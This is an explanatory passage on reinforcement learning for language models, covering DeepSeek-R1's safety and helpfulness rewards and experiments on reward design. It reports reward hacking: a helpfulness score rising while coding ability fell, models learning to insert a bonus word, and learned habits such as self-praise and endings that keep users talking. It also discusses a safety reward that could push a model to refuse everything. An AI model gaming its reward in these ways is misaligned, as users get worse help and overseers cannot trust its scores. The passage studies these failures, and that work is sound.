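DeepSeek trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe" according to the company's guidelines. The model scored each response individually, not in pairs, and the score covered the reasoning as well as the answer. A response that worked out a dangerous procedure and then politely refused could therefore still lose reward, whereas nothing in R1-Zero's training discouraged such reasoning.

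Each general request belonged to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, and only the matching reward model scored it. The reinforcement learning data contained 66,000 questions for helpfulness and 12,000 for harmlessness. A refusal is normally a safe response, so the safety reward alone would not stop a model from refusing everything. The helpfulness reward discourages this because a refusal of an ordinary request should score badly. To do well on both rewards, the model has to tell the two kinds of request apart.

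DeepSeek used these rewards in only the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps. If it kept to 32 questions per step, as in the earlier stage, it trained R1 on at most 12,800 of the 78,000 general requests available. R1 had already been through two rounds of SFT, so its large gains on chat tests in this stage don't show what the same rewards would do for a base model.

### When the model exploits the reward

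DeepSeek kept the stage short because it found that longer training on the preference reward could lead to reward hacking. In one case described in its supplement, the score from the helpfulness reward model kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell. The model was learning to raise its score in ways that did not make it more capable and apparently made it worse at programming.

A rule-based reward is harder to exploit in this way, since a wrong answer to an equation stays wrong however pleasantly the model presents it. *DeepSeek-R1* says reliable rewards are difficult to build for tasks such as writing. For these tasks, DeepSeek relied on supervised examples and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps. A practical argument for example conversations is that they give the model a good starting point, so it needs less training against a reward it might learn to exploit.

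Bhaskar and colleagues deliberately introduced a flaw in the reward to measure how quickly a model finds it. They trained Llama models that had already been through SFT, and added a bonus of half a standard deviation to the reward whenever a response contained the word "absolutely". At the start, between 1% and 3% of responses contained the word. By step 70, it appeared in 96% of the thinking model's responses and 19% of the non-thinking model's. By step 100, both figures were about 95%.

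They also looked for bad habits that nobody had planted. After ordinary training with the reward model, the thinking model's responses were on average 170 words longer. The share that ended with an offer designed to keep the user talking rose by 23 percentage points, and the share that praised themselves, for example as "comprehensive", rose by 22 points. Many people would recognize these habits from chatbots, but R1-Zero's reward did not particularly encourage them.

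The same flaws make the judged scores hard to interpret, because a language model acting as judge may share the reward model's biases. In a blind test with only 50 prompts, people preferred the SFT-started thinking Llama to Meta's much larger official chat model 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the gains are real, but the test did not include the models trained without SFT. Those models also trained for only 120 steps, so they might not remain as good after a run as long as R1-Zero's 10,400 steps.

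### Training harmlessness by reward alone

At least one experiment has rewarded a base model for safety. *AlphaAlign* reports that a small base model trained this way recognized harmful content early on. This alone does not show that the model learned to decline harmful requests.

The other experiments in this section were not designed to answer the question. Bhaskar and colleagues chose everyday requests over a broader collection partly because the broader one contained many jailbreak prompts, which are meant to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. They trained for chat quality and did not test refusals. RLSR's datasets may include some refusals among the reference responses, but a model that learns from those is learning from examples as well as reward. DeepSeek introduced its safety reward only after SFT.

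Rewarding general helpfulness may not make a base model safer. By most measures in Latif and colleagues' main test, the Olmo 3 version trained on general requests gave more harmful help than its base model, although other judges disagreed. A reward model trained on ordinary preferences might favour a full answer to a harmful question unless people had rated such answers lower in its training comparisons.

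A safety reward could reinforce refusals that a base model already produces. Yu and colleagues found that the Qwen2.5-7B base model refused about 35% of harmful questions in one set. If it refused every question at that rate, only about 1 in 1,000 groups of 16 responses would contain no refusals. Suppose a group has six refusals and ten harmful answers, and each refusal gets a reward of 1 and each harmful answer 0. GRPO gives the refusals an advantage of about +1.3 and the harmful answers about −0.8, so refusing becomes more likely without anyone writing an example. Real refusal rates vary between questions, though, and where the model always complies, training would have no refusals to reinforce.

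A meaningless response is also harmless, so by the same calculation it would earn a reward of 1 and become more likely, along with the refusals. To prevent this, the training would also need harmless requests, with a reward for answering them properly. Researchers could test this by training a base model on both harmful and harmless requests with no SFT, then measuring its refusals on XSTest.
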